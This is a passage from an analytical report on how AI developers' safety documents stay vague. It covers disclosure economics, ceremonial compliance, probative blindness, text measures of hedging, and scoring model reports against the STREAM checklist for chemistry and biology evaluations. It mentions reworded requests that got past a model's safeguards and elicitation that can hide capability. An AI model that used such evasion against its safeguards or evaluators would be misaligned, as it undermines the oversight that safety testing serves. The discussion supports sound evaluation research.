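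Unravelling also requires someone who can check the claims. Without the laboratory, all four developers could claim 90, and readers could learn nothing from the claims. Dranove and Jin therefore count a seller's own statement as disclosure only if someone can independently verify it. They describe a bureau that American fire insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee, which let makers of good devices distinguish themselves. Certificates can still mislead, because sellers sometimes exploit private information to raise their ratings, and some certifiers have financial ties to the firms they rate.

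Finally, readers may not treat silence as bad news. If they kept rating every silent developer at 52.5, only Alder would publish. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which some players held information and others guessed it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and received feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more. Readers of safety documents seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer left out.

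Organisations can also stay silent about good results. The economist V. Joseph Hotz describes markets in which even a firm with a good product may prefer to hide its quality, because better-informed customers would compare products more closely and force prices down. A developer with an excellent reputation might also leave out a minor certificate because boasting about it would suggest that the developer had nothing better to show.

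### Ceremony and decoupling

These models assume that an author knows something and decides how much to reveal. Sociologists have looked instead at why organisations have policies and committees. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as signs of proper management. Having the right plans, job titles and review boards makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and avoid blame, whether or not its work improves.

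Rules that please outsiders can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, or keeping the formal policy for outsiders while daily work goes on unaffected. Organisations also avoid close inspection, since an inspector might notice the difference. For example, a developer might set up a safety committee that meets every quarter and approves each release, while product managers choose the release dates without waiting for it. The developer could describe the committee accurately in its safety framework without anyone involved meaning to deceive. A ceremonial committee can become a real one if its members take the job seriously or journalists start asking what it has done.

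Michael Power, an accounting professor, applied similar reasoning to inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he wrote of "rituals of verification". He wanted to explain why audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals and universities. He argued that auditors often cannot judge the work directly, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. If the records are in order, the audit reassures everybody, although nobody has examined the quality of the work. Illinois's compliance audits of AI developers could likewise end up checking records without examining the quality of the safety work.

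### Probative blindness

Safety work can also mislead the people who do it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term *probative blindness* for a safety activity that raises confidence more than it improves knowledge of real problems. They looked for examples in official investigations of the battery failures on Boeing 787s, the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home-insulation programme.

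GS Yuasa, which made the Boeing 787's batteries, drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that such a fault would not spread to other cells. It documented only one such test, which used a development version of the battery and did not reach the maximum operating temperature. Thales relied on GS Yuasa's conclusion in its own risk analysis, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. The resulting assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than once in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000. A reader of the final assessment would have seen that several organisations had accepted it, but not how much it depended on a single test.

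The space shuttle Columbia was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck its wing during launch. For the previous shuttle flight, NASA staff had calculated a 99% chance that no foam would come off that part of the tank. They had left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no foam loss. Investigators later estimated the chance of foam loss at about 10%. Engineers who studied the damage while Columbia was in orbit were unsure of their findings, but the reports that reached managers conveyed less of that doubt, and managers took them as confirmation that the damage was insignificant.

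The Deepwater Horizon crew pressure-tested the cement in the well and got bad results several times. They invented a "bladder effect" to explain them, repeated the test on another pipe and accepted the result as a pass. A 472-page risk assessment of the control system for the rig's blowout preventer did not consider what eventually caused the device to fail.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage such blindness. For example, people may already be convinced that the system is safe, care more about complying with a standard than about finding risks, or have no time or money to fix what they find. A team that tests a model a week before its announced release would have no time to fix problems.

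Rae and Alexander present these causes only as hypotheses. They studied well-known failures in hindsight, and they believe that the same conditions exist in many organisations, most of which never have a disaster. Their definition is also weak because it looks for activities that leave an organisation's beliefs unchanged, and a good test of a safe battery may do that too. It is more useful to ask whether the test would have revealed a danger if there had been one. This question applies the likelihood ratio to a test instead of a sentence.

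### Legitimate reasons for vagueness

Sometimes an author is vague because nobody knows the answer. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model in two weeks can't be sure what a determined group would get in a year, so "may" could be the most accurate word. Authors can still be specific about their uncertainty, for example by giving a range or naming the languages they did not test.

Security is another good reason to withhold information. If the developer of the invented model Corvid-2 published the reworded requests that defeated its safeguards, criminals could copy them. Knowing only that 260 of the 400 requests got through would help them much less. Security therefore justifies leaving out an attack method more often than leaving out a result.

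Companies also have trade secrets to protect. xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The trade secret argument is therefore plausible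 but unproven, and it is stronger for details of training data than for safety test results.

Lawsuits like the one against GitLab also give companies a reason to avoid definite statements, even if they have nothing to hide, because a number they publish in good faith can turn out to be wrong.

A single document also has to serve many audiences. Engineers need details that would confuse a legislator, and investors may want to hear that a model is powerful while regulators want to hear that it is harmless. Governments have a similar difficulty with summit declarations, which can include only what the least willing signatory accepts.

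The public may even learn more from coarse information than from exact information. *Coarse Grades* explains how this can happen when certification is voluntary and costly. In the earlier example, where a certificate costs 12 points, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood all stayed silent. Suppose the laboratory instead published Alder's exact score but gave Birch and Cedar only a "pass". Readers would rate both at 45, leaving each with 33 after the cost. Both would apply, because 33 is better than being taken for Dogwood, whose score is 30. Readers still could not tell Birch from Cedar, but they would know that Dogwood had the weakest safeguards.

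### Whether mandatory disclosure helps

A law that requires disclosure may not solve the problem of silence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines such laws for training data and identifies three fallacies in them.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their data include personal information. People who want to know whether a company used their data would need to search the dataset, and no current transparency law gives them that right. Legislators also weakened the bill in response to objections, replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges for the number of data points.

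The *enforcement gap* arises when nobody makes sure that companies comply and tell the truth. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped such sampling. From 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. It would most likely be enforced through California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that admits to using copyrighted books could face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it may be better off disclosing too little.

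Even accurate information may not change anything, a problem Shen and colleagues call the *impact gap*. Federal rules on loans produce 50 different forms, more than American home buyers can absorb. Customers who understand a disclosure may still have no better product to switch to if every developer collects data the same way. Shen and colleagues recommend writing for journalists, researchers and charities, who can explain the details to everyone else.

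The first documents under AB 2013 varied in detail. OpenAI posted a short, general list of sources, such as publicly available data and data from users. Google published a similarly brief statement for products from Ads to YouTube, though it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

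This is only a weak test of mandatory disclosure. It covers a few early documents about training data rather than safety, and Shen and colleagues did not compare them with what the same companies had published before. Still, the case suggests that a company that can no longer stay silent may be vague instead. SB 53 has stronger penalties than AB 2013, but it lets developers decide how much detail to give, much as AB 2013 does.

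### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations may be true of the same document, but they lead to different expectations about documents in general.

If cheap talk is the main cause, developers should be vaguest where their interests differ most from the public's, such as on whether the remaining risk justifies a release. They should also become more specific once a regulator punishes false statements, because readers can then believe an exact figure and a developer with good results gains by giving one. If legal caution is the main cause, such penalties should make developers vaguer. Comparing model reports from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 could help distinguish the two explanations.

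The theory of unravelling implies that missing results are worse on average than published ones, and that gaps should shrink as independent testing becomes cheaper. If outsiders ran the missing tests and found good results as often as bad ones, cost or secrecy would explain the gaps better.

Where decoupling is common, companies with very different practices should publish similar frameworks, and a new policy should have little effect on when they release models. If a safety committee had delayed a profitable release, that would be good evidence against decoupling. If Power's argument is right, safety documents should contain pages about who reviews what and how often, but much less about what the reviewers found.

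Where there is probative blindness, tests should almost never change a decision. Authors would tend to blame the test when a result is alarming, and they would leave doubts raised in the body of a report out of its summary.

If an organisation has legitimate reasons to be vague, what it omits should depend on the subject rather than on whether the news is bad. A developer that withholds its attack prompts but publishes an embarrassing failure rate fits this pattern much better than one that withholds both.

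## Measuring language across whole documents

To compare hundreds of documents, such as model reports from before and after a new law, researchers need features they can count. Accounting scholars faced this problem first, because listed companies issue thousands of annual reports filled with standard warnings, and they developed several measures of vague language. Other researchers have since begun to count similar features in what companies write about AI.

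### Measures built for company reports

The simplest measure is the *hedge-word rate*:

hedge-word rate = hedge words ÷ all words

Hedging is wording that weakens or qualifies a claim. Researchers can measure its rate by dividing the number of hedges by the number of words. "We may run further tests, and we generally expect our safeguards to hold" has 13 words. If the researcher's list of hedges contains "may" and "generally", the rate is 2 ÷ 13, or about 0.15. If it also contains "expect", the rate is about 0.23. Some researchers instead count the share of sentences with at least one hedge, so that one sentence with many hedges can't dominate the result.

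The results depend heavily on the choice of word list. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald showed in 2011 that general-purpose lists misclassify financial language. "Liability", for example, sounds bad in everyday English but is an ordinary accounting term. A list of hedges from another field might miss phrases such as "where appropriate", which are common in safety frameworks. A program that ignores capital letters will count the month of May as the hedge "may".

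Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured *specificity*, or how far a text names particular things:

specificity = named entities ÷ all words

A named entity is something particular that software can recognise in a text, such as a person, an organisation, a date or a sum of money. "On 3 March, Kestrel Labs measured a refusal rate of 95%" has 11 words and three named entities (the date, the laboratory and the percentage), so its specificity is about 0.27. The sentence about running further tests scores zero.

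Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), who studied annual reports from 42 countries, measured *boilerplate*, which is standard wording that recurs whatever the facts of the case. The researcher first lists the four-word phrases that appear in many firms' reports, then marks every sentence that contains one:

boilerplate = words in marked sentences ÷ all words

If 3,000 words of a 12,000-word report are in sentences marked as boilerplate, the report scores 0.25. Many developers' safety documents use the four-word phrase "biological, radiological and nuclear", so an unedited list of common phrases would mark every sentence that contains it as boilerplate, including one that reports an alarming test result. There are also few frontier developers, which makes it hard to decide when a phrase is common to "many" of them.

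The *cheap-talk index* comes from research on climate promises. It relies on ClimateBERT, a language model that its developers trained on text about the climate. Software based on the model picks out the paragraphs in which a company commits itself to something and decides whether each is specific:

cheap-talk index = commitment paragraphs that are not specific ÷ all commitment paragraphs

Suppose the developer of the invented model Corvid-2 publishes a framework of 90 paragraphs, of which 40 contain commitments. Fourteen are specific, such as a promise to repeat the malware test every three months and publish the refusal rate. The other 26 are vague, such as "We will continue to strengthen our safeguards." The index is 26 ÷ 40, or 0.65.

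The index leaves out the other 50 paragraphs, so a developer that promises very little can get an excellent score. A framework whose only commitment was the quarterly malware test would score zero. The developer of Corvid-2 could also add ten precise promises about trivial matters, such as when it will update its website. That would lower its index to 26 ÷ 50, or 0.52, without removing any vague promises. The index also doesn't quite measure cheap talk in the economists' sense, because a precise promise can also require no sacrifice and be impossible to check.

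### AI risk in annual reports

Listed companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a random sample of 385 matches, only two had nothing to do with AI.

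A company can mention a risk without saying much about it, so the researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings for 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks. The largest technology firms tended to blame possible harm on other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. Meta warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". One such sentence is enough to put a company among the 43%, but it fails the reversal test, since no company would promise its investors that AI is certain to improve its products.

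None of the 444 sentences concerned dangerous capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft. A 10-K covers risks to the business and its investors, so this absence may reflect the form's purpose more than what the companies know.

Two researchers labelled each sentence independently. They agreed 95.5% of the time on whether a sentence concerned reputational risk and 90% of the time on whether it concerned legal risk. But two people who seldom use a label will agree on most sentences by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

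κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.75 for reputational risk and 0.80 for legal risk, so the reputational risk label was less reliable despite its higher raw agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement on reputational risk but only 50% on legal risk. Competitive risk had the lowest kappa, 0.60.

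Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say boilerplate is common in all the groups of companies they read, but acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) attempted something close to that with 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. A language model rated each passage about AI risk as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage, such as a remark that AI may affect the business, could appear unchanged in any report. A moderate passage names a particular area of risk, such as regulation, but does not explain how harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage does explain this. Their example describes a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date.

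In 2025, 41.2% of the British companies' reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% of all reports were rated substantive. Of the reports that mentioned AI risk, 78.5% were rated moderate and about 11% were pure boilerplate. The substantive share of this group has stayed at roughly one in ten since 2023, so companies are writing about AI risk far more often but no more specifically.

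The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contain something useful. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common rating among its passages, choosing the higher rating in a tie. A report with two substantive passages and three moderate ones therefore counted as moderate, although a reader might learn a lot from the two substantive ones.

The text alone can't show why companies are so vague. Jaworski and Sutton consider inexperience, fear of lawsuits, a wish to satisfy regulators and the general conventions of annual reports. A new British rule may help separate these explanations. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The rule doesn't cover AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Only 6.4% of AIM reports mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared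 with 57.8% on the main market. If main-market reports become more specific while AIM reports stay the same, the rule will be a more likely cause than growing experience with AI. The comparison would be imperfect, because AIM companies are also smaller.

Public American companies must also report important events between annual reports, on a form called an 8-K. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge the tone of 7,440 such filings about AI. It labelled 66.6% positive and 18.4% negative, and the researchers conclude that companies mostly use the form for good news. But tone is a poor guide to content, since a positive filing about a signed contract can be highly informative. The paper also gives these figures without comparing the model's labels with a human reader's. Strauss and colleagues also point out that OpenAI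 and Anthropic, as private companies, did not have to file such reports.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, usually with a model card. These cards resemble large developers' model reports more than annual reports do, though most are much shorter and come from smaller groups.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the site's 500 most popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They based their keywords on the risk categories of NIST, the American standards agency. Words about information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in 183.

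The number of keywords depended mostly on who had built the model. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models. Popularity, measured by downloads, accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Software that grouped the cards by how similar their text was tended to put cards from the same developer together.

We would expect this if developers paste the same safety section into many cards. Such a section may be evidence of the developer's habits, but it is hardly evidence about the individual model. Counting keywords also fails to distinguish disclaimers from test results. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. Yet they measure how thoroughly a card documents a model by counting keywords, so a card full of these warnings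 would get a high score.

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for mentions of the EU AI Act in a far larger collection of about 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards. The search returned 2,000 cards that seemed to mention the Act. Two people read them all and kept 1,394. The study also covered discussions and records of file changes. Across all this material, most false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

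Of the 1,394 cards, 1,128 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. (The paper's text gives 1,129, but its figures for models, datasets and applications add up to 1,128.) The statements were typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners claimed to comply with the act, and others wrote that users were responsible for obeying it. One wrote that a system "may qualify" as high-risk, although the owner was better placed than most readers to determine whether it did.

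Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements are more about who is responsible than about how anyone complies. The coders agreed closely on each card's category, with a kappa of 0.91, but the conclusion is less secure because it rests on examples. The researchers did not subdivide the 1,128 statements, so the study doesn't report how many pointed to supporting documents.

Only 0.033% of all the cards mention the act, but this isn't evidence that the other owners are breaking it. A developer can comply with a law without naming it, and the act partly exempts many free open-source models from its documentation duties.

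### Reading documents by hand

For *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to study how the companies present themselves, which word counts can't capture. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "safety", "trust", "responsibility" and "accountability", and used the top 25 results for each company. The set has 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research documents, so it represents the companies' public messages better than it represents their model reports.

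The method, critical discourse analysis, examines how people use language to gain and keep power. The researchers attached codes to passages. Some codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", described the content. Others, such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors", described how a company wrote about it.

De and colleagues found that the companies presented safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but left unclear who would face the consequences if a model caused harm. The companies welcomed regulation if it was light, or "surgical", as Anthropic put it. They also described safety as work that is never finished and compared AI with nuclear power and aviation. De and colleagues argue that such language makes the companies look like indispensable guardians of safety while limiting outside control.

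Other readers could interpret the same passages differently. Anthropic compared AI with aviation while arguing that any industry with potential harms needs evaluations. A critic might say Anthropic was borrowing aviation's reputation for safety, but an engineer might take the comparison as a standard to hold the company to. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules because the wrong ones might place "unfair blame". This advice is self-interested, but it passes the reversal test because plenty of people want stricter liability.

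Two of the researchers developed the codes together and tried them on small batches of documents, then one of them coded the full set alone. They report no agreement statistic, which is common in interpretive research but leaves open whether another team would reach the same conclusions. Their search terms also made some of the results likely, because a search for "responsibility" will naturally find documents that discuss it a lot. The lack of clear accountability is a stronger finding. The search favoured documents that use the word "accountability", so the search terms can't be the reason those documents don't explain who would answer for a harm. The researchers have published their documents and codebook, so others can check their work.

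### Length and density

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, containing about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take nearly 32 hours. The article gives an average of about 30,700 words per system card, which presumably leaves out the shorter model cards, since the average for all 22 documents is about 21,600. Anthropic's reports were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was for GPT-6 Astra, listed at 28,000 words on *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website from the same project.

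A longer report may contain more evidence or just more words. Jaworski and Sutton cite a 2017 study by Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, which found that American 10-Ks had become both longer and more repetitive. Campsie and colleagues counted words but did not measure repetition, so their figures don't show whether model reports are also becoming more repetitive. They did find that even reports full of numbers are hard to compare, because companies often run different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings.

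Dividing by length can also give a good report a low score. Suppose the model report for Corvid-2 has 10,000 words and 300 named entities, which gives a specificity of 0.03. The developer then adds 20,000 words of test transcripts with 60 more named entities. Specificity falls to 0.012, although readers have lost nothing and can now check the tests. A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring each section separately, starting with the one that explains why the company released the model.

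### What the counts can show

A high hedge rate may be a sign of honesty. Anthropic hedged when it admitted that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's weapons threshold. A ranking that favors low hedge rates would put that admission below "We take safety seriously", which contains no hedges.

Confident writing can also be of little practical use. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) studied websites that claim to tell developers which duties they have under the act. These websites give automated advice rather than official documents, but they are a convenient test of the measures. The researchers described six imaginary AI systems to each of eight checkers, which produced 48 reports. They counted a sentence as hedged if it contained any of 213 words or phrases, and the average rate of hedged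 sentences was 0.650, or about two in three.

The researchers then found that, on average, 84% of sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need" did not give the user an instruction to carry out. The checker that hedged least, doing so in 34% of its sentences, was not one of the two that did best on instructions. When the researchers also counted statements of legal duties as useful, the average fell from 84% to 33%, so the result depends heavily on what a user needs.

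Tao and colleagues would keep some hedges, because some legal questions depend on facts that a checker doesn't have. They suggest that a report give its present conclusion, identify the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer. The same advice would suit a report on an AI model. The statement "Corvid-2 may help attackers" becomes much more useful if the developer adds that it has tested only requests that people reworded by hand, and that it will withdraw the model if automatic rewording defeats the safeguards more than 5% of the time.

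Specificity has a similar weakness, because the things a text names may be irrelevant. "On 3 March, Kestrel Labs spent $95 on cake" has three named entities in nine words, a specificity of 0.33, which is higher than the 0.27 for the laboratory's sentence about the refusal rate. Similarly, 64.5% of the British annual reports that mentioned an AI supplier counted as substantive on that subject, compared with 10.4% of those that mentioned a risk. Jaworski and Sutton point out that this is partly because naming a supplier already met one of the criteria.

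Companies that know about a measure can also tailor their documents to score well on it. They could delete "may", insert dates and names, and reword common phrases without running any extra tests. A language model could make these changes in minutes. Scores are therefore more trustworthy for documents written before anyone was scoring them.

Researchers increasingly use language models to read the documents too, and then have to check the models' work. Jaworski and Sutton compared their model's labels with one person's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages that mentioned an AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged did mention one. But it also labeled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong, so the researchers reviewed every passage with that label by hand.

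The model did less well at sorting risks into ten types. Jaworski and Sutton measured this with the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of labels two readers have in common divided by the number that either used. If one reader labels a passage "cybersecurity" and "regulation" and the other labels it "regulation" and "reputation", the similarity is one third. The average for the ten types was 0.33. The main text gives no agreement figure for the substantiveness rating, on which their best-known result depends. They call the rating approximate.

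A low similarity between a model's labels and a person's doesn't prove that the model's are worse. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a language model sorted passages into 24 types of risk. Its average similarity with a human coder ranged from 0.51 to 0.76, depending on the coder, and the average similarity between human coders ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Jaworski and Sutton could not make this comparison because they had only one human annotator. That person also settled the final labels after seeing where the model disagreed, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

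None of these studies provides a validated index of vagueness for the reports that accompany frontier models. To build one, researchers would first need several people to rate the same passages independently and agree reasonably well. They would then have to show that reports with better scores are more informative. For example, they could ask volunteers to read different companies' reports and predict how each model would do in an independent safety test. If the index worked, volunteers should make better predictions from the reports with better scores.

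## Scoring model reports against reporting checklists

A checklist can show which facts a model report leaves out, while a word count can show that the report is vague but not what is missing. The people who write the checklist decide in advance what an outsider would need to know about a safety test, and raters then look for each item in the published report. Medical researchers have long used such lists, including the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a detailed checklist for tests of dangerous abilities in AI models.

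### What STREAM covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for describing a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give a model and then score. The first version covers only benchmarks on the misuse of chemistry and biology. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it. The criteria concern only how a developer describes its tests, so a full description of a badly designed test can earn full marks, even if it makes the flaws clear to any biologist.

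The criteria fall into six categories. The three criteria under *threat relevance* cover the link between a test and a danger. The developer must explain what kind of attacker it is worried about and which of the model's abilities would help that attacker. It must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability, and it must print a sample question with an answer. In one invented example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about fixing laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of danger and calls for further testing.

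*Test construction, grading and scoring* has nine criteria. Three cover the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. The other six apply only to tests with open-ended answers. If people grade the answers, the developer must describe the graders, their procedure and how closely they agreed. If a model grades them, the developer must name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with another grader's.

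The three *model elicitation* criteria cover the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Readers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing time the model had. A safeguard that blocks answers during a test can make a model seem less capable than it is, and an attacker may later get around that safeguard.

The three *model performance* criteria are the score, its margin of error with the number of test runs, and the results under different conditions. In most cases, McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give the highest score as well as the average, because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

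*Baseline performance* has five criteria. If the developer compared the model with people, it must state who they were, how they scored, and how much time, help and motivation they had. If not, it must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a panel of experts who decide what score would be worrying.

The last category, *results interpretation*, has five criteria, each applied once to the whole report. The developer must state its conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed that conclusion, and how dangerous the model might become in the next few months as people find better ways to use it. It must also state how much time its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them.

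Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. If a report meets both, the criterion is "satisfied" and earns one point. If it meets only the minimum, the criterion is "partially satisfied" and earns half a point. Otherwise it earns nothing. For the margin of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer that gives only the interval gets half a point, while one that gives only the number of runs gets nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion, but they kept the half points to reward honest, incomplete efforts.

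Facts count only if they appear in the model report itself. This rule prevents a developer from scattering its evidence across documents. Google, for example, would lose marks for any required detail about Gemini 3 Pro that it published only in a second document. A developer may leave out details that would help an attacker, provided it shows them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

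### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports published between April and June 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to score well on it. The results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was, because these were among the most detailed reports of the time, and some other companies had published no report on their main model or too little about its ChemBio tests to compare.

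For most of the tests, two analysts independently rated every criterion, noted the passages they relied on and wrote a short explanation. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They ran short of time with the Gemini report, so only one analyst rated it before the meeting. Before finalising the ratings, they sent each company's safety team a summary and considered any objections.

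Reed and colleagues then recorded, for each criterion, the best rating that any test in any of the reports had earned. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one test, another eight were only partly met at best, and seven were not met by any test.

Neither paper explains why the summary has 23 criteria when STREAM has 28, but it is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Either humans or a model grade open-ended answers, and STREAM has three criteria for each case. It also has three criteria for developers with a human baseline and two for those without one. Counting only three criteria for each of these choices removes five from the total.

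The combined figure is higher than the score of any single test because it takes the best part of each report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another test in the same report, on long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. Each company did some things that the others didn't, so all three could have improved their reports by copying one another.

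Sample questions were among the seven items that no report provided. Anthropic described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions required planning. Developers may fear that a published question would help an attacker or end up in later models' training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question from a set does little harm, and that a developer can black out details such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

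The reports also lacked full details of elicitation. All three companies had reasons to withhold some of them, since a good prompting method may be commercially valuable or useful to an attacker. But without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent body review the full details and publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

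None of the companies stated what results would falsify its conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to do this, and give a hypothetical example in which a developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it will move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and testers getting past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Anyone can later compare the results with this rule.

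Anthropic came closest, because it published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but it did not explain how the results would combine. Suppose Corvid-2, the invented model from earlier sections, exceeds the threshold on two of five tests. If its developer never said how many would be too many, the developer can call those results reassuring before a release or alarming when it wants research funding. OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" for internal use, so at least one company has already done some of the work needed for such a disclosure.

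Developers can object that the science of these tests is too young for fixed rules, and that experts should weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues largely accept this. They propose that developers publish an indicative list of results that would be worrying, without promising to stick to it, and revise it as they learn more. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a reader who sees the original list can at least ask why the developer departed from it.

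Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 model report, so these findings may be out of date. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a later Anthropic system card described the testing environment, the tools available to the model, comparisons with people, and thresholds for ruling abilities in or out. That may be an improvement, but the indicator lists the kinds of detail a card contains, while STREAM also sets a minimum for each. The card might still fall short on elicitation if it named the methods without describing them.

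### One virology test, two answers

A missing detail can change what a reader concludes from a score. All three reports included some form of the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In this test, a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 report listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

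OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested o1 and o3 on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The answer format can matter this much because a list of options reveals part of the solution. On a question with five options, a random guess will be right 20% of the time if exactly one is correct, but only about 3% of the time if one or more may be correct, because there are 31 possible combinations. A model can also pass the single-answer version by recognising the one true statement or ruling out the four false ones, whereas the multiple-answer version requires it to judge all five. The single-answer version may therefore stop distinguishing between good models sooner.

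| | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer (reported by OpenAI) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| All correct answers (tested by SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

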